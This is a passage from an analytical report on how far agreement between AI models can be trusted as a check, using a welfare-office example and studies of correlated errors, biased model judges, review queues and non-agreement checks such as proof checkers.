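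More accurate models also tended to share more errors. One possible reason is that better models no longer get easy questions wrong, so their remaining errors are on questions that are hard or misleading for all models. A pair of better models can still be a more reliable check. If p1 and p2 fall from 10% to 5% while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, false agreement drops from 4.6% to 3.1% of false claims. But the second model now catches only 38% of the first one's false acceptances, down from 54%. The office could trust the pair more, but it would have less reason to pay for the second model.

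The way the office sets up the check can also cause shared mistakes, because models that search the same database or read the same document pick up the same errors. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels, and that it breaks Condorcet's independence condition. In the housing benefit case, a hundred models given only the €2,700 figure would have been no better informed than one.

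Identical prompts can have the same effect. If the office asks every model whether €2,700 is more than €1,500, none of them will check whether €2,700 is the right number. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that when one model answered a set of questions independently, there was no detectable pattern in which questions it got wrong together. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt, or the same random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices). This supports the idea that prompts can create shared errors, but the experiment used repeated runs of one model, so it does not show how large the effect is across different models.

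An office can change its prompts and give its checkers separate sources, but it can't change what the models learned in training. Buying models from different companies solves only part of this problem, and experiments are needed to measure how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that leading models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions, so people who combine them may overestimate how diverse the models are.

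### Why agreement is still evidence, but of unknown strength

A defender of panels could reply that none of this makes agreement worthless. Even with a correlation of 0.4, a second approval more than halved the share of false claims in the earlier example. That is correct, and Bayes' rule gives the exact strength of the evidence. After the first model has accepted a claim, a second acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the following ratio:

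(chance that the second model accepts if the claim is true) / (chance that it accepts if the claim is false)

Both chances refer to claims that the first model has already accepted. In the earlier example, the second model accepted all the true claims in this group. When the models' errors were independent, it accepted 10% of the false ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that a claim was true by ten. At a correlation of 0.4, it accepted 46% of the false ones, and its approval multiplied the odds by about 2.2. At a correlation of 1, it accepted all of them, so its approval left the odds unchanged.

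The ratio can even fall below 1. Suppose the second model accepts every false claim that the first accepted, because the same bad arguments produce errors in both, but rejects 40% of the true claims that the first accepted. Its approval then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.6, so a claim that both models accept is less likely to be true than one that the first accepted and nobody checked. Such pairs of models are probably rare, but an auditor who sees only the approvals can't rule them out.

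Unanimous agreement can also become weaker evidence as a panel grows. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed police line-ups in which ordinary witnesses pick out a guilty suspect about half the time. They assumed a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly, so that nearly every witness would choose the suspect whether or not the suspect was guilty. If ten witnesses all choose the same person, a bad line-up becomes a more likely explanation than ten witnesses independently recognising the culprit. With a 1% chance of a bad line-up and even odds of guilt at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% certain, and beyond a certain point each additional witness made guilt less certain.

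AI models accept true claims more reliably than those witnesses recognised suspects, so the effect should be weaker but not absent. Suppose again that 20% of claims are false and that each model normally accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, independently of the others. But in 1% of cases, a fault in the shared prompt makes every model accept any claim. If one model accepts a claim, the chance that the claim is false is about 2.9%. If three models all accept it, the chance drops to 0.4%. With nine it rises to 0.6%, and with twenty to 1.9%. Twenty working models would rarely all accept even a true claim, so unanimous approval suggests that the fault has occurred. Li and Hai reach a similar conclusion for panels whose errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, where unanimous approval can be a sign that the models have failed together.

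How often the models agree doesn't show whether their agreement is reliable either. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user can't tell a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. They also calculate that independent judges disagree more than people might expect. In a panel of twenty who are each right 90% of the time, each side gets at least two votes about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. A panel that splits much less often than this may share errors, or its questions may just be easy.

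To work out how likely a draft is to be right when both models accept it, an office would need to know what share of its drafts are wrong, how often each model accepts wrong drafts and right ones, and how often the models make the same decision on each kind. Users rarely have these figures for their own cases. Methods that need no ground truth can detect some shared errors, but they can't estimate all of these figures. If the office knows only each model's separate error rates, the most it can safely assume is that the pair lets through no more wrong drafts than the better model would alone.

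Measuring the rest takes a lot of checking. Among 200 wrong drafts, an office would expect about two joint approvals if the models' false-agreement rate was 1%, and about nine if it was 4.6%. If a fifth of all drafts are wrong, people would have to check about 1,000 drafts against the payslips and the regulation to find 200 wrong ones. The office would also have to repeat at least part of this work whenever it changed a model or a prompt, or the mix of claims changed.

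## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

To measure shared errors, researchers ask many models the same questions, grade the answers against an answer key, and look at the questions that several models got wrong. Most of these experiments use exam questions or reading tasks, because these already have answer keys. None use benefit claims or licence applications, so the rate of shared errors could be different in a public office.

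### How often two models give the same wrong answer

The broadest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

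On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm matched more often than random choice would predict.

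Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong options that tempt people who half understand the subject. Two students who have never met may pick the same one, so the gap between 33% and 60% doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training. The cause matters less to someone relying on a second model, because a mistake that both models make goes unnoticed either way. The measure also doesn't account for how often two models are wrong on the same questions, so it isn't the error correlation ρ and can't be used in the formula for false agreement.

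Some pairs of models made surprisingly similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Agreement this close suggests a common origin, but a buyer who picked the two as independent checks couldn't have learned this from the companies' names.

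*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a smaller comparison with a stricter baseline, which accounted for each model's tendency to choose some answer letters more than others. On 46 science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15. They gave the same wrong answer on ten of those, compared with about five expected under the baseline. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on six of 12 questions, compared with about three expected, but that difference could be due to chance.

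### What shared judgements could do to job applicants

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also simulated a job market. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. In the simulation, up to 20 firms hired for the same job, each using a model picked at random and interviewing the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the twentieth power).

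Twenty firms that all ranked applicants perfectly for the same job would interview the same quarter and turn away the other 75%, so the result doesn't mean the models wronged a fifth of the applicants. It does show that applying to a firm with a different model gives rejected applicants less of a second chance than it might seem. A claimant who appeals from one office's AI model to another's could have the same problem.

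To look for errors, the researchers rated 450 of the CV and job combinations by hand. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, because if a person rated a CV too harshly, every model that rated it fairly would appear too generous.

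### Judges that favour models like themselves

In cross-verification, one model often grades another's answers. This raises the question of whether the grader treats all models alike, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to test. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

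similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, their similarity score is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models with the same accuracy, and a score of 1 means they always give the same answer.

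CAPA can also use the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice. If one model is split 51–49 between two options and another is split 49–51, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are almost identical.

In the experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without seeing the answer key. They calculated how similar each model was to each judge separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because models that resemble a capable judge also tend to be more accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and still statistically significant for every judge.

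The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, 51% to 41%. An auditor who used only that judge would probably have recommended the less accurate model.

Shared errors explain part of this. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. When *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used some of the leaderboard models' answers to grade the others, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason. They also underrated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

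### What a panel's vote is worth

The error correlation of 0.4 in the earlier examples is close to what Kohli measured in a real panel of nine AI judges. The judges came from seven model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human readers had chosen it.

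The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel of nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges would have provided 1.96 of those votes on average, so the last four added little.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the items. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated panels in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors on easy, medium and hard items but voted independently. The simulated majorities were right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounts for all judges doing worse on hard items, but three levels of difficulty are crude, and items that are hard for people may not be hard for models. When Kohli used ten levels, difficulty still explained only 13.5% of the shortfall.

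All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had made errors independently, the expected error rate on these items would have been about 0.02%, compared with the actual 9.1%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on items where at least one judge dissented, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

Changing the prompt hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's record recovered at most 11% of the shortfall on any of the four datasets that Kohli used. On three of the four, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. An office could benefit from that only if it had the ground truth needed to identify the best judge.

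Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each item. The panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of reading tasks, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5. This comparison favours people, because the answer key is the majority view of the same 100 readers. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, the key contains their misreading, and a model that reads the sentence correctly is marked wrong. The simulation shows that people depart from the human majority more independently than models do, but it can't show that people share fewer mistakes.

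Chen measured co-failure rates on several tests. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with written answers, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The bell-curve model, fitted to the error correlations between each pair of models, predicted 2.3%, or seven to eight problems. The result is consistent with Chen's proof, but it rests on only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate is 3.0% to 8.1%.

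Other tasks gave different results. Eighteen models all failed on five of 63 programming problems (7.9%). But each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on ten of 79 questions (12.7%).

Chen concludes that open-ended questions cause more joint failure than multiple-choice ones. That is plausible, but the open-ended test used a different and smaller group of models, and 18 models are more likely than 52 to all be wrong. Multiple choice also lets weak models guess. One lucky guess keeps a question out of the co-failure rate, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of the 52 answers to believe.

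### When one model agrees with itself

A cheaper check is to ask one model the same question many times and trust the answer if it rarely changes. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected for a course assignment. The students asked GPT-4.1 or one of its two smaller versions each question 50 times, taking the questions from GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition.

GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in 62% of cases, but only 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. Still, for every model and test, answers that changed less were more likely to be right.

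GPT-4.1 is an old model, with a version date of April 2025, so the 48% is a poor guide to how often current models are confidently wrong. The experiment also tests repeated answers from one model rather than answers from a panel of different models. Repetition can expose random slips but not a fixed misconception from the model's training, which a second model might not share.

Some of the consistency may not have reflected knowledge. Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 of the science questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but it suggests that the model was partly choosing by position. Collecting fifty answers to a question wouldn't reveal this habit if the options stayed in the same order.

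### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers it correctly appears to make the same mistake. A few such errors can greatly increase the measured rate of shared mistakes. Suppose two models make independent errors on four-option questions, and 3% of the key's answers are wrong. The table shows how often the two models would choose the same option when both are marked wrong.

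| Real accuracy of each model | If the key is correct | If 3% of the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 36% |
| 75% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 33% | 73% |

Accurate models make few real mistakes, so errors in the answer key account for most of the mistakes they appear to make. A flawed key would therefore make better models look more alike even if their errors were independent. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Goel and colleagues report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. CAPA doesn't remove the problem. In the same example, it would rise from 0 to about 0.19 for the most accurate pair and to only 0.02 for the least accurate. Some of the reported trend could come from flawed keys, but their effect on weak models is too small to explain why every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance.

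The bigger worry in Kohli's experiment is that some items were ambiguous. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had no answer that more than half of the human readers supported, so it is hard to call the judges' answers errors. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the readers agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a separate task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two replies, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and was worth 1.99 votes.

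Chen's mathematics result is more vulnerable to errors in the answer key. The models failed together on nine or ten more problems than the bell-curve model predicted, so about ten wrong answers in a key of 330 could account for the excess. Chen doesn't report checking the key for such errors. Automatic grading can also introduce errors. Chen's first grading program misread long answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, and Chen then regraded everything. The programming result is less vulnerable to such errors because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests.

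The comparison between multiple-choice and written science answers doesn't settle the matter either. If the key to a question is wrong, some weak model may still pick the keyed answer from a list by luck, but probably none will write it unprompted. A wrong key could therefore produce the pattern that Chen attributes to format. The written results also depend on how strictly the answers were judged. Five language models served as judges, and all 18 tested models failed on three questions if one judge's approval was enough, but on 19 if all five had to approve.

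Ding acknowledges that some of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the answer key lists B and every model tested answered D. Such questions inflate the 48% figure, though Ding doesn't estimate by how much.

Definitions can cause similar trouble. The four models in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. In about 75 of these, the models answered that people used a script for religion, while the database recorded no such use. It is a matter of judgement how much religious use is enough for a "yes". The other errors, roughly 97, are harder to attribute to differing definitions, since they concern matters such as the direction of writing.

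The best evidence that shared errors are real comes from Gorbett and colleagues. On one of their datasets, which consists of simple statements with almost no labelling errors, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", the models' text answers still had an average error correlation of 0.28. Some of these shared errors can be identified without an answer key, because if two models both accept a statement and its opposite, both are wrong about whichever one is false.

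Mislabelled and ambiguous questions probably inflate most of these figures, especially for accurate models and difficult tests. So if two models agree with each other but disagree with an official's label, an office should check the label before counting the case as an error by the models.

### Whether it helps to mix model families

A natural response to shared errors is to buy the second model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from five families. For this comparison, they used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

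With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement barely changed, going from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for false agreement, which adds chance overlap to correlated errors, explains why. When Gorbett and colleagues considered only the three families with more than one model, each part contributed 4.9 percentage points to the 9.8% for same-family pairs. Mixing families reduced the correlated part to 3.8 points but raised the chance part to 5.1, because the models' error rates differed a little, so the total fell only to 8.9%. Even that reduction disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. False agreement ranged from 0.5%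 to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, so a buyer would learn much more from testing particular pairs on the intended task than from their brand names.

Other studies seem to disagree about whether diversity helps, but they compare it with different alternatives.

| Study | Comparison | Result of mixing |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Models from different companies or the same one | Same wrong answer less often, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face |
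| Kohli | Judges from different families or the same one | Error correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.44 |
| Chen | Three similarly accurate models, or three answers from the best model | Majority more accurate by 2.7 points on average |
| Chen | Three models of unequal accuracy, or the best of the three alone | Majority less accurate by 10 points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones |

A different model is a better check than asking the same model again, as the third row shows. A model from another company is only slightly better than a second model from the same company. A vote that gives weaker models the same weight as a strong one can be worse than the strong model alone. In Kohli's panel, family was a poor guide to which models made similar errors. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude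 Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

Diversity may matter more in training than in voting. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers labelled by weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were initially less alike, presumably because the weaker model's labels contained information that the stronger one lacked. A majority vote can lose this information, since two models that make the same mistake outvote a third that doesn't.

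### What is known about the newest models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Chen's June 2026 study included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but left out models built specifically for long reasoning.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from tests run in September and October 2026. AI judges graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria that people had already applied to the same texts. Three of the judges were fast, cheap language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The researchers compared them with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Because the two kinds of judge work so differently, one might expect them to make different mistakes.

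The researchers took the 84 verdicts on graded scales where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label. The three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%, after allowing for how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to similar items. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 48%. These samples contain only the most confident errors, but when the researchers counted all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated them more often than expected, by 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the dataset.

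The human labels are a serious weakness. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those items, so many of the "errors" may be defensible opinions. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the instructions given to the models. If so, the shared errors came more from missing information than from flawed reasoning, as when the second model approved the housing benefit refusal without seeing the payslips. Better instructions could then reduce the shared errors without any change of model.

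When the researchers used each company's more expensive model, the results for Jev changed little, and 94.8% of verdicts repeated its confident errors. For the Decider, the figure fell to 79.8%. This is a weak test of whether stronger models share more errors, because the more expensive Google and DeepSeek models were older than the cheap ones they replaced. The researchers didn't test flagship models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies have since released stronger ones. None of these experiments measured how many mistakes those models make or how much their mistakes overlap.

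## When checking one model with another does help

If one model would grant a benefit claim and another would refuse it, at least one of them is wrong. If both would refuse it, an error may be less likely, but it is still possible because both may have made the same mistake. A second model is therefore more useful for picking out cases that a person should look at than for approving the rest.

This reasoning assumes that the question has one right answer, as it does when the question is whether a claimant earned less than €1,500 in March. There may be no single right answer to whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work, so two models could give different answers that are both defensible.

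### Disagreement as a warning sign

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured disagreement without asking the second model for a verdict. After the first model answers a question, the second model processes the question and answer together, and software records the probability the second model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. In their example, a Llama model answers that the US entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model assigns "1942" a low probability.

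They combine the probabilities into one score:

score = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the second model assigned to token t. The score would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token had a probability of 0.01. A high score is a warning, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

To test the score, Gorbett and Jana calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the average result was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a standard measure of the first model's own uncertainty. On school mathematics the gap was smaller, 0.62 to 0.58. On trivia questions without a source text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better, 0.78 to 0.75. With a result of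 0.73, the score is too unreliable to settle individual cases, but it would help an office decide which ones to check first.

The method scored 0.42, worse than guessing, when a Qwen model checked a Mistral model on trivia questions with a source text. The two models' accuracy differed by only one percentage point. Gorbett and Jana's explanation is that a checker with the same gaps in its knowledge doesn't rate the wrong answers as unlikely. Across all the pairs they tried on these questions, checkers with a larger lead in accuracy over the model they checked gave better warnings. On MMLU, the size of the lead made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of the same size but from different families.

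The study did not test a checker weaker than the model it checked, which is what a public body would have if it used a cheap model to check a leading company's product. All seven models were also tiny by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters.

The method of checking also matters. Gorbett and Jana compared several methods on pairs in which the checker was clearly more accurate. When they asked the second model whether the answer was correct, the results were close to guessing on three of the four tests. When the second model worked out its own answer and software compared the two, the results ranged from 0.76 on MMLU to 0.90 on mathematics. This takes more computation, because the second model has to write an answer. For the welfare office, these results suggest having the second model calculate the claimant's income from the payslips without seeing the draft, instead of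 asking it whether the draft looks right.

### An audit of German health-insurance websites

Germany's statutory health insurers publish far more web pages than their medical and legal specialists can check regularly. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a workflow that screened 56,198 pages from 84 sites. It flagged passages that might be outdated, medically doubtful or missing a legal condition, and produced 35,998 records for possible review.

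Two models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then separately sorted a small set of flagged cases. Each model could keep a case for review, send it to be checked against an official source, or mark it as having little review value. The models agreed on 138 of the 182 cases where both gave a usable result. The other 44 formed a queue for human review.

According to Möller, agreement between the two models "cannot close a case", partly because their training data may stop at around the same date. If parliament changed a benefit rule after that date and the insurer never updated its page, the page and both models would agree on the old rule. The workflow therefore keeps a list of selected recent changes in law and medicine and sends pages that involve them for a source check. Before anyone makes a public claim about an insurer, a person has to check the quotation, its context and possible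 counterarguments, and consult the official source where there is one.

Möller also tested whether pages that the workflow had set aside as low priority were free of problems. Another model reviewed 300 of them, chosen mostly from the kinds of page likely to have problems, and flagged 100. Because the pages were flagged by only one model and the sample was deliberately risky, the result is weak evidence about the other pages, but it is a good reason not to assume that low-priority pages are correct.

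The study reports no results from human review of the 44 disagreements, so it can't show how many of them involved a real mistake, or how many mistakes went unnoticed in the 138 agreements. The 80 cases that both models marked as having little value are the most worrying, because nobody has a reason to open them. Outsiders can recalculate the agreement figures from published data, but they can't rerun the audit because Möller has kept the code and prompts private.

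### What a review queue would catch and miss

A constructed example can supply the missing numbers. Suppose a welfare office's model drafts 1,000 decisions, each a grant or a refusal, and 100 are wrong. A second model decides the same cases without seeing the drafts and also gets 100 wrong. Officials review every case where the models disagree and always find the right answer. The table shows the results if the models' errors are independent and if they have a correlation of 0.4, roughly the level in Kohli's panel.

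| Outcome | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 846 |
| Only the draft wrong: officials correct it | 90 | 54 |
| Only the second model wrong: officials confirm the draft | 90 | 54 |
| Both models wrong: nobody notices | 10 | 46 |
| Total sent to officials | 180 | 108 |

Even with correlated errors, the queue is a good use of officials' time. By reviewing 108 cases, they correct 54 wrong drafts. If they had picked 108 drafts at random, they would have found about 11.

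But the queue is shorter in the right-hand column because the models share more mistakes. A manager who saw disagreements fall from 180 to 108 after a change of model might conclude that the system had improved, even though unnoticed errors had more than quadrupled.

The example may also be too optimistic. In it, disagreement exposes 54% of the wrong drafts. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of probes, which read a model's internal activity, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

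The office wouldn't know that 46 wrong drafts remained among the 892 on which the models agreed. It could estimate the number by having officials check a random sample of those cases. A sample of 200 would contain about ten errors on average. If the officials found exactly ten, or 5%, they would estimate that all 892 contained about 45.

A sample that small leaves a lot of uncertainty. Ten errors in 200 would be consistent with about 25 to 75 errors in total, and if the officials found none, there could still be about 11. The office could narrow the range by repeating the exercise each month and combining the results, as long as the models and prompts stayed the same. In the first month, officials would check 308 cases instead of 1,000, correct about 64 of the 100 wrong drafts, and have an estimate of how many were left.

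The sample has to be random, because officials who chose suspicious-looking cases would find more errors but couldn't use the result to estimate the total. A random sample can still miss problems with unusual claims. If 20 of the 892 agreed cases involved late wages, only four or five would end up in the sample. The office could check all 20 and take a random sample of the others.

Officials also make mistakes, and they may make the same ones as the models. If a model's summary of the file omits the months in which the claimant earned the wages, an official who reads only the summary will probably approve the same wrong refusal. The sample would then make the system look better than it is.

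Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tried to measure this kind of contamination. With at least two AI judges and two separate reference sets, a formula can estimate how strongly the errors in each reference set correlate with the errors the judges share. The formula assumes that one common influence affects all the judges equally. Sunkavalli tested that assumption on a panel of human raters and a panel of models from six providers, and it held for neither. Until it holds for a real panel, a simpler precaution is to give officials the payslips and the regulation, and show them the models' verdicts only after they have decided.

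### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Sampling requires people to establish the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check, the consistency floor, that can prove some shared errors without those answers. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges each statement separately. If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, so they share an error regardless of which statement is false.

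In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs. On ten pairs, both models accept the false statement, so the false-agreement rate is 10%. On six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement. Anyone can spot these six without knowing arithmetic, so the consistency floor is 6%. On the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so nobody can tell they are wrong without knowing the right answers.

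Gorbett and colleagues prove that these verdicts can't support a higher floor unless the auditor assumes something about which statements are true. How much false agreement the floor reveals depends on the models. Some models say yes too readily, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the floor revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in models' text answers, depending on the dataset.

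The check works worst on models that have learned to be consistent. They rarely contradict themselves, so their floor can be close to zero however many mistakes they share. A low floor is therefore no reason to trust a pair of models, though a high one is a good reason to reject them. In the housing benefit case, an auditor could ask both models whether the claimant's March income was below €1,500 and, separately, whether it was €1,500 or more. Because both models work from the €2,700 payment, they would probably answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Those answers are consistent, so the check would not detect any error.

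The statements must also be written so that exactly one of them is true. "The claimant is entitled to the full amount" and "The claimant is entitled to nothing" are both false if the claimant is entitled to part of the amount. A badly written pair like this can hide errors or produce false alarms.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector that uses the models' internal activity to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they are to be false. Among the top-ranked tenth of claims, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. The detector was much less accurate on kinds of material it hadn't seen in training. It also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't usually give customers.

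### Making the second attempt different

Another approach is to make the models less likely to repeat a mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried this with formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do so that software can check the program against them. A model that writes a specification from a description in ordinary language can get it wrong.

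One of their tasks was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. When they asked a model 30 times to write a specification for this task, only five attempts were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing the answer −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote would have chosen an incorrect specification.

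For each task, Dai and colleagues instead had software build two small formal languages from fragments of the model's first attempts. Both languages should be able to express the intended rule, but its parts have to fit together differently in each, so the model can't reuse the structure of one version when it writes the other. The same model then writes the specification in each language. The method accepts the specification only if a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

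To measure shared errors, the researchers looked at pairs of wrong specifications and counted how often both had exactly the same meaning. On a set of basic programming tasks, the share of matching pairs fell from 25.2% when both were in one ordinary formal language to 21.9% when they were in the two constructed ones. On harder competition problems, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The drop on the competition problems is substantial, but the drop on the basic tasks is small. Both constructed languages came from the same first attempts, so a misunderstanding common to those attempts could remain in both.

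The stricter test accepted at least one specification for 30% of the basic tasks and 9% of the harder ones, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. But the model's first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong specifications for many of them. Even with the two languages, between 50% and 81% of accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model and the test, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. An office that can send unresolved cases to a person would probably prefer the stricter test.

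A welfare office could try something similar in ordinary language. One model could fill in a month-by-month table of earnings, and another could list each condition in the regulation and look for a document that satisfies it. The experiment doesn't show that this would work outside programming, but the office could test it on old cases whose correct outcome it knows.

### Checks that do not rest on agreement

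Some checks don't depend on any other model's judgment. The simplest is to run a program on an input with a known result. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a faulty program for the list task returns −1 on the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, even though the second number is smaller than the first. Running the program once on this list exposes the fault, no matter how many models have approved the code.

Official sources can serve the same purpose for facts. A court register can confirm whether someone has an unpaid fine, and a published regulation can confirm what a rule says. Software can do some of this checking. In Möller's audit, software searched each captured web page for the passage a model claimed to quote and found it for 87% of the records. That check can expose an invented quotation, but it can't show that the content of a genuine one is accurate.

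Proof checkers are the strictest example. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that computers can check, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program checks the steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Once a proof has passed, asking other models whether it is convincing adds almost nothing.

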